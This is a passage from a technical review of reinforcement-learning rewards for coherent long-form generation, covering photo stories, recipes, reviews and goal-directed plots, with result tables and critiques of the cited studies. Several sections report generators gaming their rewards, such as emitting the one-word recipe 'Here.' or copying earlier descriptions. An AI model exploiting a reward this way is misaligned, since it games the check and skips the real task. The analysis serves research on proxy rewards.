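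One such story begins "I had a great time at the restaurant today" and then praises the food. The human reference opens with "The table of food was a pleasure to see!" and then discusses the chicken, the greens and the fruit. The two share a few words and the pairs "of food" and "food was", but no run of three words, so BLEU-3 is zero. If most sampled stories score about zero, the baseline is also about zero, so most updates barely change the model and the rest depend on chance matches of three or four words. CIDEr has a related problem, because it measures similarity to the references as a group, and the references for an album have little in common.

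Wang and colleagues call the restaurant story coherent and relevant, even though it states twice that the food was delicious and twice that the narrator had a great time. Human judgment that misses this repetition is not a strict test of consistency.

Modi and Parde (2019), in *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, reran two photo-story systems and also found that many sensible stories scored zero on BLEU-4 or CIDEr. Conversely, a story about a wedding that ends with the same sentence about flowers twice had a CIDEr score of 20.9, more than double its system's average of 8.4. It scored this high despite the repetition, which is one of the easiest long-range faults to detect.

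### A reward learned from human stories

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed adversarial reward learning, or AREL, in which a trained model computes the reward from one sentence and its matching photo. Filters that span two, three and four words extract features from the sentence, and the model combines these with features of the photo into a single number between −1 and 1. Each of the story's five sentences gets its own reward, which Wang and colleagues say guides the policy better than one overall score.

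Training alternates between two updates. One changes the reward model's parameters to increase the gap

(average reward of human stories) − (average reward of the policy's stories)

The other trains the policy by REINFORCE, with this quantity in place of the usual reward:

R(W) − log π(W)

R(W) is the learned reward of text W, and π(W) is the probability the policy assigns to W. The second term is larger for less probable texts, so it favours variety.

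This arrangement is harder to game than a fixed metric. Human stories do not contain "to have a lot of the" followed by a full stop, so if the policy starts to write it, the next update of the reward model can lower its reward. Even a grammatical sentence can lose reward if the policy writes it much more often than people do. The reward model may still miss a contradiction between two sentences, because each can look entirely human on its own.

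The objective also lacks a protection that a KL penalty provides. On average, the policy maximises its reward plus its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy for a given reward is

π*(W) = exp(R(W)) / Z

This is the formula Korbak and colleagues give for a KL penalty, but without the starting model's probabilities. If the stories with the sold boat and the burned boat receive the same reward, the odds between them would therefore move from 99:1 to 1:1 instead of staying the same.

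No real training run reaches this optimum. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best sentence would be at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the worst. Nonsensical word strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so the policy would write mostly nonsense. The method presumably works because training starts from a model trained on human stories and stops long before the optimum.

### What the raters preferred

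AREL's gains on the overlap metrics were small. METEOR rose from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4, while ROUGE-L fell by 0.2. Human raters found a much larger difference.

Wang and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each of 150 stories from the test data. In one test, workers saw a human story and a machine story for the same photos and had to say which was human. In the other, they compared an AREL story with a story from another system on relevance, expressiveness and concreteness. Another system in the comparison, GAN, used conventional adversarial training, in which the generator tries to fool a classifier that separates human from machine texts.

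| System | Taken for human | Recognised as machine | Unsure | AREL more expressive | AREL less expressive | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 22.4% | 71.7% | 5.9% | 66.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% | 67.9% | 8.7% | 59.1% | 26.4% | 14.5% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% | 80.3% | 5.9% | 59.1% | 26.6% | 14.3% |
| GAN | 34.3% | 60.5% | 5.2% | 48.5% | 32.2% | 19.3% |
| AREL | 38.4% | 54.2% | 7.4% | – | – | – |

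AREL also won every comparison on relevance and concreteness, by margins of 14 to 44 percentage points. Nobody rated the METEOR- and ROUGE-trained models, whose output was obviously poor.

It is unclear whether training on CIDEr made the stories worse, because two tests gave conflicting results. The share of stories that workers took for human fell from 22.4% for the likelihood-trained model to 13.8% after CIDEr training, although the automatic scores barely changed. This suggests that the stories got worse in a way the metrics missed. In the pairwise test, however, AREL beat the likelihood-trained model by a wider margin than it beat the CIDEr-trained one on all three qualities, which suggests that CIDEr training improved the stories.

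AREL's reward never depends on two sentences at once, yet raters preferred its whole stories, which complicates any simple account of sentence-level rewards. The reward could have improved whole stories in at least two ways without measuring consistency directly. The photos come from a single event, so rewarding each sentence for matching its photo also tends to keep the sentences on one topic. A story written from a text prompt has no photos to keep it on topic. Lowering the reward for overused stock phrases should also reduce repetition within stories.

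It is also possible that the stories became only partly more consistent, or no more consistent at all. The form asked workers which story was more coherent, but they first read instructions that defined expressiveness as "coherence, grammatically and semantically correct, no repetition, expressive language style". A story with better grammar and livelier wording could therefore win even if its sentences agreed with each other no better than before. The form's sample question shows how different fluency and consistency are. One of its two stories describes a graduation ceremony, with a speech by the dean, and ends "everyone was so happy to be married".

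No test followed a person or object from sentence to sentence, so the study cannot show whether entity continuity improved.

Modi and Parde later examined 1,010 of AREL's stories and found repeated sentences in 19.7% and sentences that read like isolated image captions in 29%. They quote a story in which "the streets were empty" and, one sentence later, "the streets were full of people". Another switches from a narrator who is excited to be graduating to a "he" who is proud of his graduation. Modi and Parde attribute the repetitions and contradictions mainly to the parallel decoders.

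The comparison with other systems supports that explanation. *Contextualize, Show and Tell*, which won a 2018 storytelling competition, also wrote each of its five sentences without information from the earlier ones, and 15.4% of its stories repeated a sentence. GLACNet, which carries information from one sentence to the next and lowers the probability of words it has already used, repeated a sentence in 2.1% of its stories. But Modi and Parde did not analyse the model AREL's training started from, so their counts cannot show whether the learned reward made these faults more or less common. They also do not report how often contradictions occurred.

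For *On How Users Edit Computer-Generated Visual Stories*, Hsu, Huang and Hsu (2019) had five crowd workers edit each of 962 AREL stories. The workers cut repetition and often replaced nouns with pronouns, such as "the kids" with "they". The researchers concluded that the model needs to track better which people and things the story has already mentioned. These edits are indirect evidence of poor entity continuity, though a repeated noun is clumsy rather than inconsistent.

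*Visual Story Post-Editing* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports average ratings for structure and coherence of 3.75 out of 5 for AREL and 3.91 for GLACNet. The stories came from separate test sets, so the gap is only suggestive, but the order is reversed on METEOR, where Modi and Parde measured 35.2 for AREL and 29.5 for GLACNet.

### BLEU as a reward for larger models

BLEU may have failed to help in 2018 because the generators of the time were small. The best evidence that it can work as a reward comes from Chang and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter language model trained on BLEU came close to one trained on a learned scorer.

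They first checked whether BLEU agrees with human preferences, using about 900 pairs of chatbot answers in which a user had preferred one answer. They computed BLEU against answers written by other language models. With five such references, the preferred answer had the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. Two strong learned scorers reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. With only one reference, written by a weak model, BLEU fell to 60.9%.

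Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 training prompts, most of them writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. Each prompt had one reference answer, and humans wrote just under half of the references in the larger pool. The policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and GRPO compared them with each other. They also smoothed BLEU. Together, the smoothing and GRPO's rescaling of small differences avoid much of the problem of near-zero scores that held back the photo stories.

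The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, where an LLM judge (a language model prompted to assess the answers) grades the responses. The imitation column shows scores from ordinary likelihood training on the same references and for the same number of steps as the reinforcement runs.

| Model | Start | Imitation | BLEU reward | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
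| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 30.1 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models, but imitation did about as well on two of them and clearly better on the third. Much of the benefit may therefore come from good reference answers, regardless of the training method. The choice of prompts also mattered. In a smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, BLEU training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3, while training on the 1,000 easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the starting score.

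The result does not overturn the finding about photo stories, where BLEU had been ineffective but not harmful. Chang and colleagues did not train on METEOR or on ROUGE alone, but they did try the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L, which gave 41.6. A harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so a string like "we the was a" would score close to zero.

None of the tasks specifically required long-range consistency. The closest was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, where a good second answer may depend on the first. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 on it after BLEU training and 76.8 with the learned scorer, a wider gap than on the other benchmarks. But Llama's two scores were almost equal, at 56.8 and 57.1, so the gap is weak evidence that BLEU training hurts long-range consistency in particular. BLEU training also did better than the learned scorer on two of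 three tests of factual accuracy. Those tests compared individual claims with web search results, so they would not show whether an answer's claims agreed with each other.

BLEU training brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 42.4 when the references came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and averaged about 300 tokens. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged about 670 tokens, the model ended at 34.6, practically where it started. Chang and colleagues suspect that unmatched n-grams accumulate as texts get longer and obscure the useful differences. The 512-token limit on training outputs may have contributed, because the policy could not match the length of a typical Gemini answer. In this experiment, BLEU was useful only for texts far shorter than stories of several thousand words.

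## Recipes rewarded for the order of their steps

In the same year, Bosselut and colleagues built a learned reward for cooking recipes that, unlike the one for photo stories, depended on two sentences at once. Recipe steps have a natural order, such as melting the butter before adding the flour, and serving last. Training on this reward brought the recipes closer to human ones in the actions they describe, but human judges did not find the steps clearly better ordered than those of a model trained on BLEU-1, which counts only single words.

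### Learning order from reversed recipes

The generator receives a dish's title and a list of ingredients and must write the whole recipe. Bosselut and colleagues had 109,567 human-written recipes for training and another 1,000 for the final test. They trained the scorer only on human-written recipes, without any ratings.

The scorer first reduces each sentence to a bag of words, the sum of its word vectors. Since a sum ignores order, "Pour the sauce over the pasta" and "Pour the pasta over the sauce" become the same vector. This was deliberate, because the scorer was supposed to learn the order of sentences, not of words. A recurrent network then reads the sentence vectors in order, updating its internal state after each one. Its final state, f(S), represents the whole recipe S.

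During training, the network processes each recipe twice, once as written and once with the sentences in reverse order (S_rev). Training minimises the similarity of the two results:

L = cos(f(S), f(S_rev))

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the network learns to represent a recipe and its reversal as differently as possible. The scorer then stays fixed while the generator trains, whereas AREL's reward model changed along with the policy.

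The absolute-order reward compares a generated recipe G with the human recipe S for the same dish:

r_abs(G) = cos(f(G), f(S)) − cos(f(G), f(S_rev))

Every word of G receives the same reward, which is high if G resembles the human recipe more than it resembles that recipe with its steps in reverse order. Because the reward measures similarity to one particular recipe, a sensible recipe that makes the dish another way can score badly, as it can under BLEU.

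The relative-order reward uses a second scorer, trained in the same way on excerpts of three to six sentences. For sentence j of the generated recipe, it takes the window G(j, ℓ) of ℓ sentences that ends with sentence j, compares it with the window S(j, ℓ) at the same place in the human recipe, and averages over the four window lengths:

r_rel(j) = ¼ Σ [cos(f(G(j, ℓ)), f(S(j, ℓ))) − cos(f(G(j, ℓ)), f(S_rev(j, ℓ)))], for ℓ = 3, 4, 5, 6

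Here S_rev(j, ℓ) is the human window in reverse order. The words of sentence j receive only r_rel(j). Because sentences are matched by position, if the generator opens with a harmless extra step, such as washing the vegetables, every later sentence moves down one place and the reward compares it with the wrong part of the human recipe.

### "Here." and other short recipes

Neither reward has a term for grammar or completeness. Under self-critical training, the generator soon learned to produce simple texts that scored well, including the one-word recipe "Here." When Bosselut and colleagues left out the comparison with the reversed recipe, the generator produced "Serve." and "Here's direction." Restoring the comparison reduced the problem.

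They do not explain why such texts score well, but the scorer's design suggests two reasons. A one-sentence recipe is the same forwards and backwards, so its steps cannot be in the wrong order. The final state of a recurrent network also tends to depend most on the latest input. Human recipes often end with serving, while their reversals end with the original first step, so the scorer may score "Serve." alone as if it were a recipe in the right order.

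The main remedy was the mixed loss that Paulus and colleagues had used for summaries. The best models gave the reinforcement loss a weight, γ, of 0.97 and the likelihood loss a weight of 0.03. In trials with γ at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, a low value gave the scorer too little influence and a high one damaged the language.

Rewards based on overlap metrics also had to be combined with the likelihood loss. With BLEU-4 as the reward and no likelihood loss, the generator's BLEU-4 on the test recipes was 1.38, compared with 4.74 for likelihood training alone. Mixing in the likelihood loss, with γ = 0.99, raised BLEU-4 to 5.42.

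Rewards for coherence still have loopholes. *READ More than What You See* (2026) trains models to write audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. Part of the reward is for fitting the preceding descriptions. A model could earn this part by repeating them, so the researchers added a mask to prevent copying. Without a separate reward for length, the model tended to produce short, generic descriptions.

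### Better actions, hardly better order

Word overlap with a human-written recipe is weak evidence that a recipe works, so Bosselut and colleagues compared actions instead. They used a lexicon to turn each recipe into a sequence of cooking actions, and then into the changes those actions cause in location, composition, cookedness, temperature, shape or cleanliness. They applied the usual overlap metrics to these sequences. BLEU-1 measures whether a recipe contains the same actions as the human one, BLEU-4 whether it contains the same short runs of actions, and ROUGE-L how well the overall order agrees. Every model below except the first was trained on a reward mixed with the likelihood loss.

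| Training | Words: BLEU-1 | Words: BLEU-4 | Actions: BLEU-1 | Actions: BLEU-4 | Actions: ROUGE-L | Changes: BLEU-1 | Changes: BLEU-4 | Changes: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 26.86 | 4.74 | 31.23 | 4.83 | 28.51 | 51.92 | 26.35 | 50.21 |
| BLEU-1 | 31.16 | 5.60 | 32.28 | 5.09 | 29.34 | 52.63 | 25.43 | 51.58 |
| Absolute order | 23.70 | 4.25 | 28.22 | 4.44 | 27.88 | 47.93 | 24.47 | 50.15 |
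| Relative order | 27.75 | 4.88 | 34.37 | 5.60 | 29.36 | 58.31 | 29.14 | 53.08 |
| Relative order + BLEU-4 | 29.58 | 5.26 | 35.13 | 5.55 | 29.33 | 59.13 | 29.19 | 52.46 |

The absolute-order reward, the only one of the two that takes the whole recipe as input, did worse than likelihood training in every column. Bosselut and colleagues attribute the relative-order reward's success to its finer credit assignment. That may be right, but the two rewards differ in how much text they compare as well as in which words get the credit. A fair test would give every word the average of all the window scores, but they report no such run. They did vary the longest window from three to six sentences, and longer windows gave better action and state-change scores.

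The relative-order reward clearly beat BLEU-1 on which actions and state changes the recipes contain, but a model trained on CIDEr, which does not measure sentence order, came close, with 33.93 for actions and 57.00 for state changes. The order reward's advantage is clearer on short runs of actions, where it scored 5.60 against 5.09 for BLEU-1 and 4.81 for CIDEr. On the overall order of actions, relative order and BLEU-1 nearly tied, at 29.36 and 29.34. This is odd for a reward designed to teach order, although state changes did gain 1.5 points.

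The sequences also record each of the cook's actions but not the ingredient it's applied to, so they can't show whether the onions chopped in step two are still chopped in step nine.

In the sample recipes for "Royale Casserole", the likelihood-trained model's version repeats the steps of adding cheese and stirring, and ends with serving the result over noodles. In the relative-order model's version, the mixture is spooned into a greased casserole and baked, as in the human recipe. But this version leaves out the broccoli, turkey and mushrooms on the ingredient list, so the dish is essentially baked cheese sauce. The likelihood-trained model's version does use the broccoli and mushrooms.

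A strawberry pie recipe shows a different fault. The ingredients include a pie shell that is already baked, and the filling needs no baking. The relative-order model generates a recipe that pours the filling into the "baked pie shell" and then puts the pie in the oven for ten minutes. Bosselut and colleagues explain that their scorers encourage common sequences of steps, and pies usually go in the oven. A reward for typical order can therefore favour a typical step over one that fits the particular recipe.

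### What the judges preferred

For 100 test recipes, three crowd workers each compared the combined model (relative order plus BLEU-4) with the likelihood-trained model and with the BLEU-1 model. The combined model beat the likelihood-trained one on all four questions, including action order (45.3% to 37.7%). The comparison with the BLEU-1 model was much closer. The table gives the share of judgments favouring each model; the rest were ties. "Long" means that the human recipe had more than 100 words.

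| Question | All: BLEU-1 | All: combined | Long: BLEU-1 | Long: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.391 | 0.383 |
| Correct use of more ingredients | 0.327 | 0.363 | 0.267 | 0.392 |
| Completing the dish in the title | 0.353 | 0.377 | 0.325 | 0.418 |
| Action order | 0.410 | 0.403 | 0.433 | 0.442 |

Bosselut and colleagues conclude from the long recipes that their reward "improves global coherence in long text". Most of the evidence for this concerns ingredients and titles. The published shares are consistent with 120 judgments, from three judges for each of 40 long recipes. If that count is right, the combined model won on action order by 53 judgments to 52, which is no evidence that it orders steps better.

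Ingredient use would be 47 to 32, a sizeable lead. But if the 79 judges with a preference had each tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in nine. The evidence is weaker still because three judges looking at the same pair of recipes are not independent. On the other 60 recipes, BLEU-1 was slightly ahead, by 66 to 62. The advantage may well grow with length, as they suggest, but the sample is too small to settle it.

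Using every ingredient requires some long-range control, since the generator has to track what it has already used, but this is more a matter of agreement with the prompt than of agreement between distant steps. The judges also never rated recipes from a model trained on the relative-order reward without BLEU-4. The experiment modestly supports the claim that the combined reward makes longer recipes more complete, but offers almost no support for the claim that it makes their steps more coherent than training on BLEU-1 does.

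### Three related rewards

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, object that the reversed text is only one of many wrong orders. Ten sentences can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Their generator receives the first five sentences of a hotel or restaurant review and writes the next five. One scorer rates coherence, or whether the two halves belong together, and learns by comparing real continuations with shuffled ones and with continuations of other reviews. The other rates cohesion, or whether each sentence follows from the one before. The generator is rewarded by how much its text outscores the average bad example.

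Judges compared 200 of the resulting hotel reviews with reviews by the likelihood-trained model and preferred them on coherence by 37.23% to 31.80%. These figures exclude suspected spammers, whom Cho and colleagues defined as judges who preferred the reward-trained model's text to the human text more than 40% of the time. With all judges included, the coherence lead shrinks to 39.25% against 37.63%, and the reward-trained model falls slightly behind on cohesion. The exclusion rule does not obviously favour that model, since it removes people who liked its output, but the result is weak because it depends so much on which judges are included.

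Also, neither scorer accounts for word order across all ten sentences. The coherence scorer covers all ten but treats each as a bag of words, so it can't distinguish "Mara sold Nora the boat" from "Nora sold Mara the boat". The cohesion scorer accounts for word order but covers only two sentences at a time.

*What Makes A Good Story?* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes ReCo-RL, a system that writes stories about photos. Its reward has three parts: relevance to the photo, a language model's estimate of how likely each sentence is to follow the previous one, and a penalty for repeating phrases from earlier in the story. Crowd workers judged its stories more coherent than those of a model trained on BLEU, by 72.3% to 18.9%, although ReCo-RL's BLEU-4 score was two points lower.

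The next-sentence score can hardly explain so large a margin, because the two systems scored almost the same, 12.74 and 12.40. The likelihood-trained model scored only 7.92, yet the workers preferred ReCo-RL to it by a smaller margin, 57.7% to 34.3%. This suggests that people found the BLEU-trained stories less coherent than the likelihood-trained ones, even though their next-sentence score was higher. If so, training on BLEU may have done harm. But nobody compared those two models directly, and similar comparisons with AREL by Wang and colleagues had suggested the opposite.

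The repetition penalty probably contributed more. It compares each sentence with all the earlier ones, so it applies however far apart they are. One BLEU-trained story ends with "at the end of the night, we had a great time" twice in a row, and a sentence like that can plausibly follow itself.

In *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective*, Sun, Yang and Yousefzadeh (2020) trained a classifier that could tell with 94.21% accuracy whether two sentences came from the same paragraph. They used its score to reward GPT-2 for 500-token passages. Despite the title, the reward compares the whole passage with the prompt, not each sentence with the next.

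The resulting text stays near its topic but makes little sense. Given a prompt about severe breathing problems, the model keeps to vaguely medical subjects but says that "Salt serves as a source of antibiotics". Given one about the PlayStation 5, it writes about consoles for several paragraphs and dates the Internet to the 19th century. Sun and colleagues checked the outputs only by hand, and they concede that wording and grammar were sometimes less natural than in ordinary GPT-2. Here a reward for coherence seems to have improved topical focus but made the text somewhat less fluent, the reverse of what people usually expect from proxy rewards.

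*Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) continues the general approach with large language models, using linguists' accounts of discourse structure in the reinforcement stage of training.

### A contradiction twenty sentences later

*A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) divides coherence into cohesion, consistency and relevance. Scores over neighbouring sentences mostly concern the first. The simplest such reward appears in Wu and Hu (2018), *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the policy picks sentences from a news article to form a summary. Besides ROUGE, it receives the sum

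C = Coh(s₁, s₂) + Coh(s₂, s₃) + … + Coh(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

where Coh is a learned score for two adjacent sentences.

As with the burned boat, such a sum misses a contradiction between distant sentences. Suppose Mara is an only child in sentence 5 of a longer story, and her brother is waiting on a station platform in sentence 25. Sentence 25 appears in only two terms of the sum, one with sentence 24 and one with sentence 26, and neither term depends on sentence 5.

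Wider windows help only a little. A 100-sentence story contains 4,950 pairs of sentences, of which 99 are neighbours and 485 fit inside a six-sentence window. Without a human reference, a local score can detect the contradiction only if the story repeats, close to the scene at the station, that Mara has no siblings.

*Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) examined an earlier coherence scorer that was trained only on adjacent sentences. The scorer could tell original news articles from shuffled ones more than 90% of the time. But when a text was made incoherent by altering a negation, it preferred the correct version in only 46% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. When a pronoun's gender was changed instead, the figure was 49%.

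Their own scorer, a larger pretrained model that reads the whole text, reached 78% and 100% on the same tests. It too was trained to score using only original and shuffled articles, so training on sentence order can make a scorer sensitive to more than order. Much of the improvement over the other scorer may come from the larger model's pretraining rather than from the longer span of text it reads. The articles were also short, at most 600 tokens.

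A good result on shuffled text can be misleading. In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018), a model that ignored sentence order did relatively well at rating the coherence of real texts. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues made the shuffling test harder by moving blocks of five sentences instead of single ones, which leaves most neighbouring pairs intact. They used GPT-2's probability for each version to guess which was the original. Average accuracy across news, legal texts and Reddit stories fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five. People reading the news articles still got 94% right with the larger blocks. On the Reddit stories, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 53.8%, barely better than chance, even though its probabilities can depend on hundreds of preceding words.

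## Plots rewarded for approaching a chosen ending

In *Controllable Neural Story Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) let the user choose an ending, such as two people falling in love. They rewarded a generator for events that tend to come shortly before that ending, however the events were worded. The trained generator reached the ending in 94% of its stories, up from 36% before this training, and readers found its plots somewhat more coherent. But the reward depends only on verbs, so it stays the same whoever performs the action.

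### Stories as chains of events

The generator writes events instead of sentences. *Event Representations for Automated Story Generation with Deep Neural Nets* (Martin, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2017) introduced this format because almost every sentence in a story collection occurs only once, which gives a model little to learn from. An event has four slots: subject, verb, object and one other word. Software replaces most nouns with a broader category from the dictionary WordNet, and each verb with its class in VerbNet, which groups similar verbs.

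Mark Riedl, a co-author of both papers, gives an example in The Gradient's *An Introduction to AI Story Generation*. In a version of the event format with an extra slot for the preposition, "Sally repeatedly shot her cheating boyfriend in the bedroom" becomes (person-1, murder-42.1, male.2, in, area.5). The event omits that the man was Sally's boyfriend and that he cheated, so a later scene about the affair would have nothing to refer back to.

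The policy chooses each event from P(eᵢ₊₁ | eᵢ), so its only input is the previous event. If Mara dies in the second event and the third concerns someone else, the policy has no record of her death when it writes the fourth. Even a perfect reward could not teach this policy to keep treating her as dead, and at most could teach it to avoid events in which characters die.

### How the reward measures progress

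A reward given only at the chosen ending would come too rarely to guide training. Tambwekar and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which gives partial rewards along the way. For each verb class v and goal class g, they calculated two quantities from a collection of stories:

r₁(v) = log Σₛ (lₛ − dₛ(v, g))

r₂(v) = log (k / N)

The sum covers the stories in which v comes before g. lₛ is the length of story s, and dₛ is the number of events between the two verbs, so r₁ is larger when v tends to occur close to the goal. It also grows with the number of such stories. N counts all uses of v, and k counts those that precede the goal. The reward is

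R(v) = α · r₁(v) · r₂(v)

where α is a normalising constant. With "admire", the class that includes falling in love, as the goal, "marry" has a reward of 0.8733. "Risk" gets only 0.1856, because it precedes the goal in just one story, although it comes directly before it there.

The printed formula cannot produce this behaviour, because k is never larger than N and so r₂ is never positive. For example, two verbs might each precede the goal in half of their uses, in ten stories of 15 events. If one occurs three events before the goal and the other ten, r₁ is log 120 ≈ 4.8 for the closer verb and log 50 ≈ 3.9 for the other. Multiplying these by r₂ = log 0.5 gives −3.3 and −2.7, so the closer verb gets the lower reward. A negative α would correct this, but it would then favour verbs that rarely precede the goal. The published values are positive and in the intended order, so the software presumably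 calculated something slightly different.

The reward enters the gradient one event at a time:

∇J(θ) = R(vᵢ₊₁) ∇ log P(eᵢ₊₁ | eᵢ)

This simplifies credit assignment but encourages the policy to jump straight to verbs next to the goal. To prevent that, Tambwekar and colleagues sorted the verbs by reward and split them into clusters at natural gaps in the values. During training, the next event's verb had to come from the next cluster towards the goal, while the policy chose the other slots freely.

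They argue that the gradient also protects coherence because an improbable event produces a smaller update, but the formula has the opposite effect. With a standard softmax output, the update to the chosen verb's score is proportional to R(1 − p), where p is the verb's probability. A verb with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1R, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.99R. In ordinary REINFORCE, the larger updates are offset because the policy seldom picks improbable verbs, but the cluster rule forces it to pick them.

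### Shorter plots that reach the goal

The training data were summaries of romance films, about 34,000 events in all. Each held-out event opened a new story, which ended when it reached "admire", when the model produced an end marker, or after 15 lines.

| Source | Goal reached | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 35.52% | 48.06 | 7.11 |
| Reward and clusters | 94.29% | 7.61 | 4.90 |
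| Reward without clusters | 15.82% | 5.73 | 7.32 |
| Human stories | 20.08% | – | 7.57 |

Without the clusters, training on the reward more than halved the goal rate, so the rule about which verb may come next seems to be the main reason stories reach the goal. This version also had the lowest perplexity, so a model can evidently become good at predicting the next event without moving the story toward the chosen ending.

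Events are hard to read, so 26 people translated them into sentences and were told to add no details. These are parts of one nine-event chain. Tambwekar and colleagues do not say whether the chain came from a generator or from the human stories.

| Event | Translation |
|---|---|
| relative, disappearance | My cousin died. |
| person 1, meet, female | Alexander met her. |
| physical entity, marry | They hugged. |
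| physical entity, cheat, pack | They robbed the pack. |
| physical entity, admire, social gathering | They adored the party. |

"Physical entity" does not identify anyone, so it is unclear from the events whether the same people hug and later commit the robbery. The translators' use of "they" makes the chain read more like a story about the same people than the events do.

For the human test, Tambwekar and colleagues recruited 175 crowd workers and excluded 25 who failed a check question or left answers blank. Each worker read a story from the trained generator, one from the untrained generator and one from the human collection, and rated nine statements from 1 to 5. The trained generator's stories scored significantly higher than the untrained generator's on having a plausible order of events and on following a single plot. The two generators' stories did not differ significantly on whether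 each sentence made sense next to its neighbours.

The plot as a whole improved while the local connections stayed about the same, which is the reverse of the usual worry about proxy rewards. But the workers read only five stories from each generator, so the result depends heavily on which five they read. The trained generator's stories also tend to be shorter, which leaves less room for their plots to drift.

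### Turning events back into sentences

A usable story generator has to turn plot events into sentences without the 26 human translators. Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *Story Realization*, using plots from Tambwekar and colleagues' generator. They found that the network Martin and colleagues had used for the step often ignored the event and wrote a grammatical sentence about something else, so the text could be incoherent even when the chain of events was coherent.

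Part of the difficulty is that the generated events are unusual. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tried five translation methods in turn, moving to the next whenever a method's confidence score was too low. The first method finds a similar event in the training data and edits the accompanying sentence. It handled 94.91% of events taken from human stories, but only 55.71% of events from the plot generator.

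Even the improved system adds details that are not in the plot. One event records only that a character was amused, but in the finished sentence the character is surprised to learn that someone "is actually Mrs Conners". The plot generator has no record of this revelation, so later events can easily contradict it.

A separate memory tracks which name belongs to which numbered character. This helps with one part of entity continuity, but it isn't a result of the reward. In the human test, 64 people rated stories from the new system and 58 rated stories from the older network. Ammanabrolu and colleagues left out the questions about long-term coherence, which they considered the plot generator's job. The study therefore did not test whether the plot stayed coherent after translation.

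### The same reward applied to GPT-2

Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, avoided the translation step by training GPT-2 to write whole sentences. They started with a small, 117-million-parameter version fine-tuned on science-fiction plot summaries and used essentially the same verb reward. They could no longer force the choice of verb, because replacing the verb in a finished sentence often makes the sentence nonsensical. Instead, they gave a sentence the full reward if its verb was in the current cluster or the next one, a smaller reward if it skipped ahead, and no reward otherwise.

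Their introduction puts the resulting goal rate at 50%, but their results are lower: 41.95% for "admire" and 33.47% for a second goal, "discover".

They then left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a second network to choose among its suggestions. At each step, GPT-2 writes 25 possible next sentences. A program extracts facts from the story so far, in the form (subject, relation, object), and collects them in a knowledge graph. The second network, or selector, estimates Q(G, a), the total reward to expect if sentence a follows a story with graph G. It learns by moving this estimate towards

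y = r + 0.99 · max Q(G′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward and the second term is the best value available after adding the sentence. A sentence can thus earn credit for where it leads as well as for its own verb.

| Generator | "Admire" reached | "Discover" reached | Sentences per successful story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.74% | 18.86% | 15.0 / 15.3 |
| GPT-2 after reward training | 41.95% | 33.47% | 8.7 / 9.7 |
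| Selector without graph | 72.25% | 96.19% | 4.5 / 4.6 |
| Selector with graph | 91.74% | 98.09% | 4.8 / 4.7 |
| Selector with graph, reward-trained GPT-2 | 94.70% | 98.73% | 5.1 / 4.4 |

These rates look less impressive given the number of attempts. GPT-2 alone reached "admire" in 16.74% of stories with up to 15 new sentences, or roughly 1.2% per sentence. If there are 25 independent candidates at each of 15 steps, the chance that at least one of the 375 contains the goal verb is about 99%. A simple program that picked the first such sentence would reach the goal about as often. The selector's training also favoured candidates from the next verb cluster, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test that rule without the learned network.

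### What readers thought

Sixty-four people compared pairs of stories that began with the same sentence. The published percentages correspond to 31 or 32 judgments for each comparison and goal. The table combines the judgments for the two goals and leaves out ties. Local causality means that sentences make sense next to their neighbours.

| Comparison | Grammar | Plausible order | Local causality |
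|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after vs before reward training | 7–28 | 13–25 | 10–29 |
| Selector with graph vs GPT-2 | 41–7 | 33–13 | 35–10 |
| Selector with vs without graph | 20–18 | 22–16 | 23–21 |
| Selector with reward-trained vs ordinary GPT-2 | 12–35 | 8–32 | 8–37 |

Alabdulkarim and colleagues mark every comparison as significant at the 1% level, even one in which both sides received 29.03%, so the counts are a better guide than the significance marks.

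The first row compares the same model before and after training on a plot reward. Training more than doubled the goal rate for "admire" and nearly doubled it for "discover", but readers thought the grammar and the connections between sentences had become worse. The order of events probably suffered too, although 13 to 25 is weaker evidence. The share of stories that repeated a run of four words improved, falling from about a third to under 5%. The KL penalty used throughout training did not prevent this damage to grammar and coherence.

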